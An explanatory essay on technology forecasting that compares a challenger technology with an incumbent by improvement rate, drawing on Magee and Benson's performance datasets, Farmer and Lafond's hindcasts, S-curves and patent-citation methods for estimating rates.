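# Judging a Rising Technology by Its Rate of Improvement Rather Than Its Current Level

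## Level, rate and returns to research

Technology forecasting is the study of how the performance, cost and use of technologies change over time. One of its standing problems is how to judge a young technology that does the same job as an established one, but worse. Most technologies are weak at first because few people have worked on them and nobody yet understands what limits them, while the established rival may have had decades of refinement. A direct comparison therefore usually favours the established technology, even when the newcomer goes on to replace it. Some researchers propose comparing how fast the two are improving instead. Christopher Magee, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and his colleague Christopher Benson did much to make that comparison measurable. People now make the same argument about young approaches in AI.

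In this section, the incumbent is the established technology and the challenger is the newcomer. People arguing about a challenger's prospects tend to confuse three quantities. The challenger's level is how well it performs at a given date. Its improvement rate is the percentage by which that performance grows each year. Its returns to research are the percentage gain in performance from one percent more cumulative research.

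A technology can improve quickly and still perform far worse than its rivals. *A functional approach for studying technological progress* (Koh and Magee, 2008) tracked energy storage devices from the 1880s to 2005. Capacitors improved faster than any other device in the study, but still stored only about a hundredth as much energy per kilogram as the best batteries. Neither the rate nor the level measures how much research the improvement took.

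### Measuring performance and its growth

Measuring a technology's rate of improvement requires a metric. Magee's group uses a "functional performance metric", which measures what a technology delivers for what it costs or consumes. Koh and Magee divide the desired output by what an engineer has to give up to get it. For energy storage, they use watt-hours per litre, per kilogram and per inflation-adjusted dollar. Using a ratio keeps size alone from counting as progress, since a bigger battery holds more energy without being a better one. Benson and Magee (2015), in *Quantitative Determination of Technological Improvement from Patent Data*, also ask that the metric include the factors that affect a purchase, and give watts per dollar as the example for solar panels.

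The choice of denominator can reverse a ranking, so a claim that a challenger is behind is incomplete without a unit. In Koh and Magee's data, lithium-ion and lithium-polymer batteries beat lead-acid batteries on energy per kilogram from about 1980, but no battery had overtaken lead-acid on energy per dollar by 2005.

With a metric in hand, Benson and Magee describe performance over time as

q = q0·exp(k·t)

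where q0 is performance at the starting date, t is the number of years since then, and k is the improvement rate. Taking logarithms turns this curve into a straight line with slope k. In practice they collect dated performance figures for a technology and fit the line.

The constant k is a continuous rate, so the gain over one year is exp(k) − 1. For small values k and the yearly gain are nearly equal, but k = 0.65 means a gain of 92 percent a year, not 65 percent. Benson and Magee worked with 28 technology domains, each a set of inventions that perform one function using the same body of knowledge. The rates came from a dataset that Magee and other colleagues had compiled. Values of k ranged from 0.03 to 0.65, with a mean of 0.23.

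| k | Gain per year | Years to double | Years to grow tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 (slowest of the 28 domains) | 3% | 23 | 77 |
| 0.10 | 11% | 6.9 | 23 |
| 0.23 (mean of the 28) | 26% | 3.0 | 10 |
| 0.35 | 42% | 2.0 | 6.6 |
| 0.65 (fastest of the 28) | 92% | 1.1 | 3.5 |

The last column also bears on how soon anyone can know k. Gordon Moore, whose 1965 forecast of exponential growth in the number of components on a chip became "Moore's law", worked in a field where performance rose tenfold in three and a half years. In *Progress towards a "more useful theory" of Engineering Innovation*, a talk at the Santa Fe Institute, Magee (2008) remarked that an engineer in batteries or turbines would have needed a career of about 40 years to see as much change. At that pace, a decade of data contains less than one doubling, and ordinary measurement error can obscure the slope.

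Magee argues that technologies improve exponentially because inventors build on what already exists. The improvement they can make in a year is therefore proportional to the level the technology has reached, and anything that grows in proportion to itself grows exponentially. A rival explanation for Moore's law is that chipmakers made the forecast come true by planning around it. Magee replied that he knew of more than 40 long-run cases of exponential improvement, at rates from about 1 to 45 percent a year, and that nobody had issued a forecast for any of the others. I find his reply convincing for exponential improvement in general, though planning could still have affected how fast chips improved.

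### How long overtaking takes

Suppose both technologies keep their rates, and define the gap as the incumbent's level divided by the challenger's on the same metric. Each year the logarithm of the gap shrinks by the difference between the two rates, so the challenger draws level after

years to overtake = ln(gap) / (k of challenger − k of incumbent)

Suppose an incumbent is ten times better than a challenger, and the incumbent improves at k = 0.10 while the challenger improves at k = 0.35. The challenger catches up in about 9 years, which is the natural logarithm of 10 (2.30) divided by the difference in rates (0.25). By then the incumbent has become 2.5 times better and the challenger 25 times better.

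The time needed to close the gap grows with the gap's logarithm, so a hundredfold gap takes 18 years, only twice as long as a tenfold one. The result is more sensitive to errors in the rates. If the challenger's true rate is 0.20 and not 0.35, the tenfold gap takes 23 years to close, and at 0.10 it never closes.

The same arithmetic explains why many replacements are sudden. In this example, the challenger performs at 47 percent of the incumbent's level three years before the crossing and more than twice as well as the incumbent three years after it. Benson and Magee argue that a whole domain that improves fast can likewise go from uncompetitive to dominant in very few years, often after decades of steady improvement. They expect a domain that improves much faster than its competitor to win eventually in almost every case, apart from a few resistant niches. That can take decades. A capacitor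 that starts a hundredfold behind batteries, and whose k exceeds theirs by 0.10 a year, would need 46 years to catch up.

### Where the rate comes from

One technology may improve faster than another because it responds better to research, or because the research on it is expanding faster. To separate the two, suppose that performance follows a power law in research:

q = c·R^r

Here R is cumulative research, meaning all the work done on the technology so far, c is a constant that sets the performance reached with one unit of research, and r is the returns to research. With r = 0.5, one percent more research adds about half a percent to performance, and doubling performance takes four times the research. (Machine-learning researchers fit a similar curve to a model's error against its training computation, and call the power the scaling exponent.)

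Now let cumulative research grow exponentially from a starting amount R0 at a rate g, so that R = R0·exp(g·t). Substituting this into the power law gives

q = c·R0^r·exp(r·g·t)

which is the equation for steady improvement again, with

k = r·g

The algebra adapts an older result about production. Forecasters have long described falling costs either as an exponential decline with time, which generalises Moore's law, or as a decline with a power of cumulative production, known as Wright's law or the experience curve. The review *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024) classes these as separate families of curve, but both can hold at once if cumulative production grows exponentially, as *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) points out. This relation is called Sahal's identity, and *How well do experience curves predict technological progress*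 (2017) found that it fitted the paper's data on costs and production well. Replacing production with research gives k = r·g.

Suppose a challenger and an incumbent have the same c and the same r of 0.5, but the challenger has had a hundredth of the incumbent's research. The square root of a hundredth is a tenth, so the challenger is at a tenth of the incumbent's level, even though its returns to research are the same. The whole gap exists because the challenger has had less research, which a buyer would not see by comparing the two products.

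It is equally easy to make the opposite mistake of attributing a difference in rate to the technologies when it comes from the growth of research. If r is still 0.5 for both, but research on the challenger grows at g = 0.8 while research on the incumbent grows at 0.1, the challenger's k is 0.40 and the incumbent's is 0.05. This eightfold difference comes entirely from the growth of research. A g of 0.8 means that cumulative research more than doubles every year, which a field can sustain while it consists of a few small groups, but not for long afterwards.

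When the two cases are combined, the challenger's high rate of improvement is good grounds for expecting it to catch up with the incumbent, but not for expecting it to pull ahead. The challenger starts at a tenth of the incumbent's level and gains on it by 0.35 a year, so it catches up after 6.6 years, when its cumulative research also equals the incumbent's. If research on it then slows to the incumbent's pace, both technologies improve at 0.05 a year and stay level. A forecaster who extended the old rates for another ten years would wrongly expect the challenger to be 33 times better than the incumbent.

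So an estimate of returns needs a record of research as well as a record of performance. Magee's talk has figures for a rough estimate. Between 1965 and 2004, annual research spending rose from $125 million to $28 billion for integrated circuits, from $150 million to $9 billion for turbines, and from $150 million to $51 billion for pharmaceutical drugs. The growth rates are about 0.14, 0.10 and 0.15 a year. When spending grows exponentially for a long time, cumulative spending comes to grow at the same rate, so we can use these rates for g. According to Magee, performance improved by 35 percent a year for circuits, 4 percent for turbines and under 1 percent for drugs. Dividing k by g gives returns above 2 for circuits, about 0.4 for turbines and below 0.1 for drugs.

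The estimate is crude because it uses only two spending figures per industry, but the returns vary very widely between industries. Research grew at similar speeds in all three, so by this estimate differences in returns account for nearly all of the difference in their improvement rates. Magee concluded that research spending explains little of why industries improve at different rates. He also suspected that improvement partly drives research spending, since better products bring in revenue and companies spend some of it on research.

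Benson and Magee used the number of US patents in a domain from 1976 to 2013 as a measure of effort, and found no statistically significant correlation with k (0.33, p = 0.085). This is weaker evidence against k = r·g than it first appears, because the equation ties the rate to the growth of research and a patent count measures its total. The equation is harder to reconcile with a finding cited in *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) that exponential improvement continued even where the number of patents did not grow exponentially. If g varies and r is constant, k should vary too.

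Research done elsewhere may account for part of this. Benson and Magee note that about 90 percent of the patents cited by a domain's patents come from outside the domain, so its own research is a small part of what it draws on. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* also reports a study of military products in the Second World War, in which accumulated production experience and a separate trend over time contributed about equally to falling costs. Estimating r from a domain's own budget therefore means attributing to that budget some progress that came from other people's work. The equation is still useful for asking whether a high rate reflects a responsive technology or a surge of effort, but it is too simple to be a law of how research produces progress.

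### When the curve flattens

A power law with a constant r has no ceiling. Richard Foster, a consultant at McKinsey, drew attention to ceilings in *Innovation: The Attacker's Advantage* (1986), which popularised the technology S-curve. Foster plotted performance against research effort. The curve starts almost flat, steepens, and flattens again as the technology nears its limit. Schilling and Esmundo (2009), in *Technology S-curves in renewable energy alternatives*, explain that progress is slow at first because researchers understand the fundamentals poorly and spend much of their effort exploring different paths. Progress accelerates once they know which work is most productive and concentrate on it. Near the technology's inherent limits, each further gain takes more effort than the one before.

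People often plot the S-curve against time instead of effort, but the two curves have the same shape only if effort is spent at a constant rate. Schilling and Esmundo warn that when effort changes, the curve against time can flatten much too early or fail to flatten at all. A promising new technology that loses its funding will look mature, while an older one can still look far from its limits if its budget is growing fast.

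Schilling and Esmundo use a standard formula for the S-curve, the logistic:

y = L / (1 + a·exp(−b·i))

where y is performance, L is its limit, i is cumulative investment in research, and a and b are constants that fix the curve's position and steepness. Differentiating it shows that each further unit of research raises performance by a fraction b·(1 − y/L). At a tenth of the limit this is 90 percent of its initial value, at half the limit 50 percent, and at nine-tenths of the limit 10 percent. With the same spending every year, k therefore falls to a ninth of its former value as the technology climbs from a tenth of its limit to nine-tenths.

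A flattening curve therefore limits any forecast that assumes a constant rate. Suppose an analyst measures k = 0.35 for a technology that is at a tenth of its limit, though nobody knows where the limit is. At a constant rate, it would reach the limit in 6.6 years. On the logistic curve with steady spending, it would be at 59 percent of the limit by then. If the limit is below the incumbent's present level, the technology will never overtake the incumbent, whatever the formula gives. Flattening can also help a challenger, because an incumbent near its own limit will be easier to catch than its past rate implies.

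People are bad at judging a technology's limits. Schilling and Esmundo recount that in 1979 IBM decided ferrite-oxide disk drives had reached their maximum recording density, and switched to thin-film technology. Hitachi and Fujitsu kept using ferrite oxide and reached eight times the density that IBM had thought was the limit. Fitting a curve to past data is no more reliable. Magee noted that a logistic curve fitted to Moore's original data implies a ceiling below 10,000 for a measure that had reached about a billion by 2008.

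Schilling and Esmundo's work on geothermal power shows how hard it is to estimate a technology's limit from early data. They fitted a curve with a limit of 276 kilowatt-hours per dollar, about ten times the best value observed, and it matched the data very well (an adjusted R-squared of 0.95). But the fit kept improving as they raised the limit further. Early in a curve, the limit has hardly begun to affect performance, so the data contain little information about where it is.

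Long records give some support to those who ignore limits altogether. Koh and Magee found no clear flattening in energy technologies over more than a century, and Benson and Magee report that many of their faster domains had not slowed appreciably in over 35 years. These records are somewhat selected because, as Benson and Magee suggest, the domains that people keep developing and studying are probably the ones that improved quickly. Koh and Magee's storage record also spans a change from lead-acid to lithium batteries, so storage as a whole could keep improving while individual designs levelled off. A constant rate is therefore a safer assumption for a broad function than for one design. Challengers are often single designs, and for those a forecaster needs some reason from physics or engineering to think that the limit lies above the incumbent's level.

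## Measured improvement rates for thirty technologies

Comparing how fast two technologies improve requires a long performance record for each, and such records are scarce. Benson and Magee note that finding the improvement rate of a single technological domain can take more than 30 hours of searching, and that the data may not exist for some domains. By 2020, Magee's group had rates for 30 domains.

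### From performance records to a rate

In the Santa Fe talk, Magee contrasted ratio metrics like Koh and Magee's with a simple "figure of merit", such as the speed of a transistor. An engineer can often raise a figure of merit by making the device hotter or more expensive. Magee also preferred metrics that no scarce natural resource constrains, partly because they show simpler patterns. Choosing metrics this way probably makes exponential curves more likely to appear, since a shortage of materials can stop progress.

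Magee, Basnet and colleagues (2014) extended the approach to 28 domains in *Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance*. Barry, Triulzi and Magee (2017) report in *Food Productivity Trends from Hybrid Corn* that the 2014 study examined 71 metrics, so a domain's published rate is often one of several that the data could support.

*Functional performance improvement data and patent sets for 30 technology domains* (Triulzi and Magee, 2020) uses some metrics that are not ratios, such as lumens per lamp for LEDs, transistors per die for computer chips and kilobits per second for wireless transmission. An LED lamp that gives twice the light at twice the price counts as progress on this metric, whereas the metric for incandescent bulbs is light per dollar. The rates for LEDs (0.362) and incandescent bulbs (0.045) therefore cannot be used together in the overtaking formula, even though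 both lamps do the same job.

The researchers took their figures from scientific articles, magazines and industry reports, and favoured long series from credible sources. The dataset has about 400 observations. Solar panels account for 35, but half of the domains have 11 or fewer, and 3D printing and fuel cells have five each.

To fit k, the group uses only records, meaning figures that beat every earlier one. Where a series is long enough, it also drops data from before 1976, when its patent data begin. Using only records is reasonable for tracking the best technology available, because a mediocre product launched in 1990 doesn't show what engineers could do that year. But a domain that stops improving produces no new records, so there is no new data to change k.

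Magee and colleagues fitted performance against time and also against measures of effort, including patents and revenue. All 28 domains had a high-quality fit against time, but fewer than half had one against patents. The estimated returns to research also varied with the measure of effort, while k did not. This is a practical reason to prefer k, even for someone who would rather know the returns.

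### One domain from raw data to rate

Barry and colleagues describe each step for hybrid corn, which breeders produce by crossing two inbred lines. They measure yield in bushels per acre. Their data came mainly from trials that universities in Illinois, Ohio and Kentucky run on the varieties sold in those states, and from the yields that seed companies report in their patents.

The raw numbers are very noisy. In one set of Illinois trials, a single variety yielded 162 bushels per acre at one site, 180 at another and 119 at a third, so the best site yielded 1.5 times as much as the worst. At the rate of improvement the group eventually adopted, breeders would need 34 years to raise yields by that much. A run of good weather or a change of test site could therefore easily look like progress.

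Barry and colleagues dealt with this in several ways. For the state trials, they averaged yields across regions in each year. For the patents, they took the best yield reported in each year, which should be closer to the state of the art than an average. They also devised a correction for weather, using varieties that the Illinois trials had included in the same region for several years running. Because the seed had not changed, changes in its yield were mostly due to weather. Dividing the best yield in a region by the yield of the unchanged variety removes the effect of the weather that both experienced.

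Estimates of k ranged from 0.012 to 0.024, depending on the source. The best yields in patents filed between 1985 and 2010 gave 0.015. Yields take 58 years to double at 0.012 and 29 years at 0.024. Triulzi and Magee use 0.012, which is based on 20 annual figures from 1996 to 2015.

Corn's rate is uncertain by a factor of two, even with thousands of trial results. Rates based on five or six observations may be no more certain, even when the line fits well. Benson and Magee estimated that even a perfect theory of improvement would explain only 80 to 84 percent of the variation in k across the original 28 domains, because the measured values of k are inaccurate. They describe the error estimates behind this figure as subjective.

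### How widely the rates differ

The table gives the four fastest and four slowest of the original 28 domains, followed by the two that the group added later.

| Domain | Metric | k | Observations | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optical information transmission | Bandwidth × distance per dollar | 0.651 | 13 | 1988–2002 |
| Wireless information transmission | Kilobits per second | 0.504 | 15 | 1970–2009 |
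| Magnetic resonance imaging | Resolution per second per dollar | 0.475 | 6 | 1980–2006 |
| Semiconductor memory | Transistors per die | 0.432 | 20 | 1959–2007 |
| Combustion engines | Watts per kilogram | 0.057 | 24 | 1896–2002 |
| Incandescent lighting | Lumen-hours per dollar | 0.045 | 9 | 1883–1990 |
| Milling machines | Horsepower relative to accuracy | 0.034 | 6 | 1939–2012 |
| Electric motors | Watts per kilogram | 0.031 | 11 | 1881–1993 |
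| Permanent magnets (added) | Energy per unit of volume | 0.048 | 18 | 1917–2008 |
| Hybrid corn (added) | Bushels per acre | 0.012 | 20 | 1996–2015 |

Few of the first 28 domains are near their mean of 0.23. Fifteen have rates of 0.156 or less, and the other thirteen have rates of 0.24 or more. The faster group consists mostly of technologies that store, send or process information, along with medical scanners, LEDs and genome sequencing. The slower group includes engines, motors, batteries, aircraft and power lines, but also camera sensitivity and electrical telecommunications.

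A forecaster with little data on a new technology could use this pattern as a starting guess. Competing technologies often belong to the same group, so large differences in k between them are less common than the full range suggests.

### Does the faster domain win?

Benson and Magee expect that a domain improving much faster than its competitors "will almost always eventually (even shortly) dominate the competitive markets". Their reason is that improvement rates are reasonably consistent over time.

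The dataset is not a direct test of this, because it records performance but not market share, and few of its domains compete on a shared metric. Electric motors and combustion engines are both measured in watts per kilogram, and engines improved nearly twice as fast. Yet carmakers are replacing engines with motors, because the battery was the weak part of an electric car, not the motor. An improvement rate helps predict a winner only if the metric covers whatever is holding the product back.

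The premise that rates stay steady is easier to check, and the dataset contains at least one clear exception. The metric for passenger aircraft, number of passengers multiplied by speed, grew at k = 0.122 between 1926 and 1975, and the exponential fits those years almost perfectly (R-squared of 0.98). Had that rate continued, the best airliner of 2015 would have scored about 130 times higher than the best of 1975, but no airliner came close to that.

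Other technologies have stalled too. *Examples of Progress for a Particular Technology Stopping* (2023), by the research group AI Impacts, presents 11 long data series with 23 periods of progress and 18 plateaus. The periods of progress lasted between 5 and 78 years, averaging 20, so a rate can hold for two decades and then fail. AI Impacts was collecting examples of progress stopping and identified the plateaus by eye, so its count does not show how common stalls are among technologies in general.

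### Forecasts from past data

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested steadiness more systematically. They modelled the logarithm of a technology's cost, y, as a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

Here μ is the average yearly change, which is negative when costs fall, and n(t) is a random shock in year t. Without the shocks, this is the same exponential that Magee's group fits, with −μ in place of k.

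In an ordinary straight-line fit, a technology that has a bad year is expected to be back on the line the next year. In a random walk the loss is permanent, and progress resumes at the usual rate from the new position. A forecaster should therefore start from the latest figure rather than the fitted line, and should expect errors to grow as shocks accumulate.

Farmer and Lafond tested the model by hindcasting, or forecasting from a past date using only the data up to that date. They began with 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. For each technology, they estimated μ as the average of the five yearly changes across six consecutive years of costs. They forecast every later year in the record, then moved forward a year and did it again. This produced 8,212 forecasts, of which they analysed the 6,391 that were for up to 20 years ahead.

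If the shocks are independent of one another, the expected size of the errors is

E[(error / K)²] = (m − 1)/(m − 3) · (τ + τ²/m)

The error is the difference between the actual and forecast logarithms of cost. K, the estimated standard deviation of the yearly changes, measures how erratic the technology is. The forecast is for τ years ahead and uses m past yearly changes.

The first term in the last bracket, τ, comes from future shocks, which would cause errors even if the forecaster knew the true rate. The second, τ²/m, comes from error in the estimated rate. This error matters more the further ahead one forecasts, and a longer record reduces it. The two terms are equal when τ = m, so when a forecast reaches further ahead than the record goes back, error in the estimated rate contributes more than future shocks do. The fraction at the front raises the total to account for estimating K from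 few observations. It is 2 when m is 5 and close to 1 when m is 30.

Taking the square root gives the typical error as a multiple of K:

| Past yearly changes (m) | 5 years ahead | 10 years ahead | 20 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.5 | 7.7 | 14.1 |
| 16 | 2.8 | 4.3 | 7.2 |
| 30 | 2.5 | 3.8 | 6.0 |

For a technology with K = 0.10, a typical ten-year forecast based on five yearly changes is wrong by a factor of 2.2. With 30 yearly changes, the factor falls to about 1.5.

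The actual errors grew with the horizon as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. Farmer and Lafond attribute this to correlation between successive shocks, so that one unusually good year tends to follow another. When they added this correlation to the model, it matched the errors at nearly every horizon. They chose the strength of the correlation to produce that match, using a value well above the average they found in the individual series. The match is still informative because a single value had to fit 20 horizons.

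The best evidence for steady rates is that forecast errors shrank as the record of past data grew from 4 yearly changes to 16, by roughly as much as the model predicts for a constant rate. If rates had drifted a great deal, the older data would have been misleading and a longer record would have helped less. Beyond 11 years, progress seems to have been slightly slower than forecast, though few of the series are long enough to test this.

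Even if improvement rates are steady on average, the rate for a single technology can change a lot. Triulzi and Magee estimated k = 0.293 for genome sequencing, using data from 1970 to 2004. In Farmer and Lafond's series, which starts in 2001 and covers 13 years, the cost of sequencing a genome fell at a rate of 0.84 a year. A forecaster relying on the earlier rate would have badly underestimated how fast sequencing would improve. Switching to a different explanatory variable is unlikely to prevent such mistakes. In the follow-up hindcasts of *How well do experience curves predict technological progress*, forecasts from cumulative production were only slightly better than forecasts from time, and when one method missed by a lot, the other usually missed in the same direction.

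The model can also be used to test the claim "almost always eventually (even shortly)". Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improve faster are also more erratic, with K at about 0.02 plus 0.76 times the improvement rate. By the simple formula, the earlier example's challenger, which starts at a tenth of the incumbent's level and has k = 0.35 against the incumbent's 0.10, catches up in about 9 years. If we have 20 past yearly changes for each technology, and performance is as erratic as cost, Farmer and Lafond's method with correlated shocks gives the challenger a 14 percent probability of being ahead after 5 years, about 50 percent after 9, 76 percent after 15, 85 percent after 20 and 93 percent after 30.

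So this test supports "eventually" but not "shortly", even for a challenger whose k is three and a half times the incumbent's. The calculation also assumes that both true rates stay constant for those 30 years, and the hindcasts provide little evidence over that long a period.

### Which technologies get measured

The sample may also be biased, because people probably keep developing, patenting and studying only the technologies that improve faster than the current state of the art. Benson and Magee offered this "Darwinian" explanation for why domains with more recent patents tend to improve faster, but it also weakens their claim about dominance. If 100 challengers all improved quickly for five years and 70 then stalled and disappeared, a researcher looking for 30-year performance records would find only the other 30. The researcher would conclude that fast technologies keep their rates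 and usually win, even though most of the original 100 failed. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real proportion. This bias would make the claim much safer for a domain that has already improved quickly for decades than for a young challenger that has done so for only a few years.

Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts have a similar weakness. They exclude 13 technologies that showed no significant improvement over the full record, which a forecaster at the time could not have seen. One was nuclear electricity, whose cost rose at a rate of 0.13 a year. Another was American corn, whose cost was too erratic to show a clear trend, although it counts as an improving technology in Magee's data because yields per acre rose steadily. The hindcasts therefore measure how well rates persist among technologies that improved over their whole record, and are much less useful for estimating how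 often a promising technology stops improving.

Benson and Magee checked whether their results depended on the choice of domains. They split the 28 domains at random into two sets of 14, recalculated the correlations between k and their patent measures, and repeated this ten times. The strongest correlations barely changed. But this check cannot detect survivorship bias, because if all 28 domains are survivors, so are the domains in each set of 14. They acknowledge that they cannot fully answer the concern.

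Later work has covered more technologies but has not settled the question. Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020) note that the domains with reliable measurements cover less than 15 percent of US patents, and that researchers have rarely if ever measured performance over long periods in software or clinical medicine. They used patent data to estimate rates for the rest. According to a summary by ITIF (2020), a technology policy think tank, their estimates for 1,757 domains range from 1.9 to 288.8 percent a year, and more than 60 percent of the domains improve by less than 12.5 percent a year. Only about a third of the 28 measured domains are that slow. The measured sample therefore seems to overrepresent fast-improving technologies, as we would expect if the Darwinian explanation is right.

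This evidence is indirect because the wider rates are estimates, not measurements of performance. It is also of little use for studying abandoned challengers, which may have left few or no patents. A direct test would list the young technologies competing with incumbents at some past date, record how fast each was improving then, and count how many of the fast ones went on to win. Neither Singh and colleagues nor Farmer and Lafond attempted this.

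## Estimating a rate from patents

Few young technologies have decades of performance figures, but many have patents. Benson and Magee used the measured rates of their 28 domains to find which features of patents correlate with fast improvement. A forecaster could use that relationship to estimate k for a domain whose performance nobody has recorded. Benson and Magee estimated that this would take an experienced user less than three hours. They also suggested that the method could work before commercial production begins, if inventors have filed enough patents.

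### Ten measures of a domain's patents

The method starts by finding the patents that belong to a domain. Patent offices file each US patent under both a US and an international classification. Benson and Magee pick the class in each system that best matches the technology and keep only the patents that appear in both. For milling machines, these are the patents in both US class 409 and international class B23C. Triulzi and Magee explain that an ordinary classification groups inventions by either function or scientific principle, while a domain requires both.

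The resulting sets range from 154 patents to almost 150,000. They include some irrelevant patents, and a patent can belong to two domains. For example, about 1.4 percent of the patents for integrated-circuit processors also appear in the set for solar panels.

Benson and Magee then calculated ten measures for each set and correlated each measure with k across the 28 domains.

| Measure | What it is meant to capture | Correlation with k | p |
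|---|---|---|---|
| Citations received within three years, per patent | Importance and speed of use | 0.76 | 0.0000026 |
| Average publication date of the patents cited | Newness and speed of use | 0.72 | 0.000017 |
| Average age of the patents cited | Speed of use | −0.59 | 0.001 |
| Average publication year | Newness of the domain | 0.54 | 0.003 |
| Citations received, per patent | Importance | 0.48 | 0.009 |
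| Share of citations received that come within three years | Speed of use | 0.39 | 0.039 |
| Share of patents with more than 20 citations | Importance | 0.38 | 0.043 |
| Number of patents | Effort | 0.33 | 0.085 |
| Share of references that go to scientific literature | Links to science | 0.20 | 0.303 |
| Citations across domain boundaries | Breadth of knowledge | 0.11 | 0.567 |

Testing ten measures at once makes a chance result more likely. A strict correction for this lowers the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.005, and the top four measures still meet it.

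The strongest measure counts the citations a patent receives from later patents, called forward citations, within three years of publication. A patent scores well if other inventors find it useful and build on it quickly. The emphasis on speed comes from Derek Price, a historian of science, who showed that fast-moving scientific fields rely mainly on very recent papers. Benson and Magee propose that a domain's citations and performance both rise faster when its inventions are important and quickly used. They do not claim that citations cause improvement.

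The lack of a correlation with scientific references surprised them. Only 16 percent of patents in electrical telecommunications cited any non-patent literature, compared with 93 percent in genome sequencing, so the domains did differ. They repeated the test on the 100 most-cited patents in each domain and got a correlation of −0.03. They still think science may help explain the differences in improvement rates, because much of it reaches inventors through education and personal contact, which don't appear in a patent's references.

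### Why a patent count does not settle the question of effort

The null result for the number of patents leaves open whether growing effort raises the rate of improvement, because a patent count measures total research, not its growth. Suppose one domain has 20,000 patents and adds 400 a year, while another has 500 and adds 200 a year. The first has 40 times as many patents, but its total grows by 2 percent a year, while the second's grows by 40 percent. If returns are equal, k = r·g implies that the second domain improves many times faster, so ranking the two by patent count would put the slower one first.

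The count also depends on how broadly the patent classes define a domain and how readily its companies file patents. With only 28 domains, a correlation of 0.33 has a 95% confidence interval of about −0.05 to 0.63, so it doesn't rule out a real relationship. A proper test would compare k with the growth of research in each domain over the years when k was measured.

Benson and Magee's speculative explanation for the null results, the "rising sea", is that science and inventions from every field are equally available to all domains, but some domains are better able to turn them into performance. The difference might come from how strongly a technology's components interact, or from what happens when engineers make its parts smaller. In k = r·g, the differences in k would then come from r.

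### A worked estimate

Benson and Magee's simplest model uses only the strongest measure:

k = −0.23 + 0.16·c

where c is the average number of citations that a domain's patents receive within three years. Suppose a young technology has 400 patents that together received 1,400 such citations. Then c = 3.5 and k = −0.23 + 0.56 = 0.33, a gain of 39 percent a year. An incumbent whose patents average 2.06 citations would have k = 0.10. If the incumbent is ten times better today and both estimates are right, the challenger will catch up in ten years.

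The estimates are too imprecise for that date to mean much. According to the paper, the model explains 53 percent of the variation in k, and the measured rates have a standard deviation of 0.17, so a typical error is about 0.12. That is tolerable for a domain with k = 0.5, but more than half of the 28 domains have a k of 0.156 or less, and for many of them the error is as large as the rate. The formula also gives a negative rate when c is below 1.44, although no domain in the sample had a c that low.

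Adding the average publication year of the patents raises R² to 0.64. Benson and Magee (2016), in *Correction*, replaced the published coefficients for this model, which now reads

k = −31.197 + 0.141·c + 0.0155·(average publication year)

The original table rounded a coefficient from 0.0155 to 0.02. Because the formula multiplies this coefficient by a number near 2,000, the rounding caused a large error. For a domain with average values of both measures, the corrected formula gives k = 0.23, while the original gives about 9.3, which would mean performance growing more than ten-thousandfold every year. The correction did not change the one-variable model.

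Even the corrected formula is unreliable for new technologies. The domains in the sample had average publication years between 1994.8 and 2006.7. For a domain with an average publication year of 2022, the formula would give a k about 0.33 higher than for one with the same citations and the sample's average year of 2000.7. That difference is due entirely to the later date, and it is larger than an average domain's entire k. There is no reason to think that technologies in general have sped up by that much.

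Benson and Magee also checked whether the method depends on recent patents. They recalculated the two strongest correlations using only patents published up to earlier cutoff dates, and the correlations held up with cutoffs as early as 2001, 12 years before their data end. They present this as evidence that the method can predict about 12 years ahead. But they compared the early patents with the same measured rates as before, and all 28 performance records start before 2001. Eight also end before then, including the record for aircraft, which stops in 1975. The check therefore shows that a forecaster in 2001 would have had enough patents to separate fast domains from slow ones, but not that the forecaster could have predicted how fast they would improve afterwards.

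### From citation counts to centrality

A forecaster who counts citations has to wait three years for them to arrive, which is a drawback when the technology is young. Patenting habits also change, so counts from different decades may not be comparable. Triulzi, Alstott and Magee (2020), in *Estimating technology performance improvement rates by mining patent data*, looked for a predictor that corrects for such changes. The best one they found was the centrality of the patents that a domain's patents cite.

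Patents and their citations form a network, and a patent is central if many chains of citation pass through it. For example, if a patent cites three earlier patents, four later ones cite it, and there are no other citations, 12 chains run through it from an earlier patent to a later one. In the full network the chains extend over many generations, so a patent with few direct citations can be central if a patent that cites it becomes the basis for a field.

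A raw count of chains tends to be higher for patents that are old or in fields that cite heavily. To correct for this, the researchers compared the real network with 1,000 shuffled versions of it. *Mapping Technology Space by Normalizing Patent Networks* (2015) describes a shuffle of this kind, which swaps citations between patents but preserves how many each patent makes and receives and how long they take to arrive. The shuffle also nearly preserves the share of citations within a patent class, which rises from 39.74 percent to about 41 percent.

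Suppose a patent has 12,000 chains in the real network, and in the shuffled networks it averages 8,000 with a standard deviation of 2,000. The patent is two standard deviations more central than expected by chance. The researchers rank this score among those of all patents filed in the same year, on a scale from 0 to 1, so a patent that scores higher than 90 percent of them gets 0.9. Ranking within each year prevents the calendar problem of the earlier model, because the average patent in every year gets about 0.5.

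The method averages the centrality of the patents that each patent in a domain cites, then averages those results across the domain. A patent's references are known as soon as it is published, so the method doesn't have to wait for later inventors to cite it. *Early identification of important patents* also supports using position in the citation network for early judgements. It tested several measures on US patents that experts had selected as historically significant. Shortly after a patent was issued, a centrality measure adjusted for age identified these patents better than a raw citation count did.

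Triulzi and Magee explain that the group used cross-validation to choose among predictors. They drew 15 of the 30 domains at random, fitted a regression with a single predictor to them, and used it to predict the rates of the other 15. They repeated this with different random halves, and with patents up to each successive year until 2015. This is a harder test than Benson and Magee's, because Benson and Magee tried many combinations of measures and judged the fit on the same 28 domains. Two versions of centrality gave the most accurate predictions, and their results depended least on the choice of domains and years. The group then fitted a regression with the better one to all 30 domains.

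The regression predicts the logarithm of k. Refitting it to the values that Triulzi and Magee published gives

k = exp(−5.02 + 6.16·C + σ²/2)

where C is the domain's average centrality. Because the relationship is exponential, small differences in centrality matter a great deal. A centrality of 0.4 gives k = 0.09, while 0.5 gives 0.17, 0.6 gives 0.32 and 0.7 gives 0.60.

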